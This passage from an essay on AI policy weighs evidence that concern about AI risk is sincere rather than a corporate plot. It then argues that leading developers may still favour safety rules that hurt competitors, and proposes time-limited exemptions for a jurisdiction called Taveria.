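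Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the theory of a corporate conspiracy is clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and others gave up valuable shares when they left their companies. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 he was asking how competing developers could be made to cooperate.

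This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell products or exclude rivals. Surveys can overstate concern if worried researchers are more likely to answer, but that wouldn't explain what Amodei said in 2013. The same evidence is much weaker when applied to the rules that companies now support, because a developer can sincerely fear AI and still favour the version of a safety rule that hurts its competitors most.

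Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, takes roughly this view. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but he thinks commercial considerations play a large part. The leading developers have spent huge sums and have little to protect them from cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. OpenAI reportedly supports a bill in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The bill could reduce a real danger and also slow OpenAI's competitors.

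Sincerity would not solve the commitment problem, because a developer that truly believes it is more careful than anyone else will see every extension as good for the world, and its government may agree. Taveria can learn more from what the incumbents will sign in 2027, before they have five more years of advantage to defend. If they believe the danger may last, they can agree in advance that their exemption will end in 2032 even if the danger remains.
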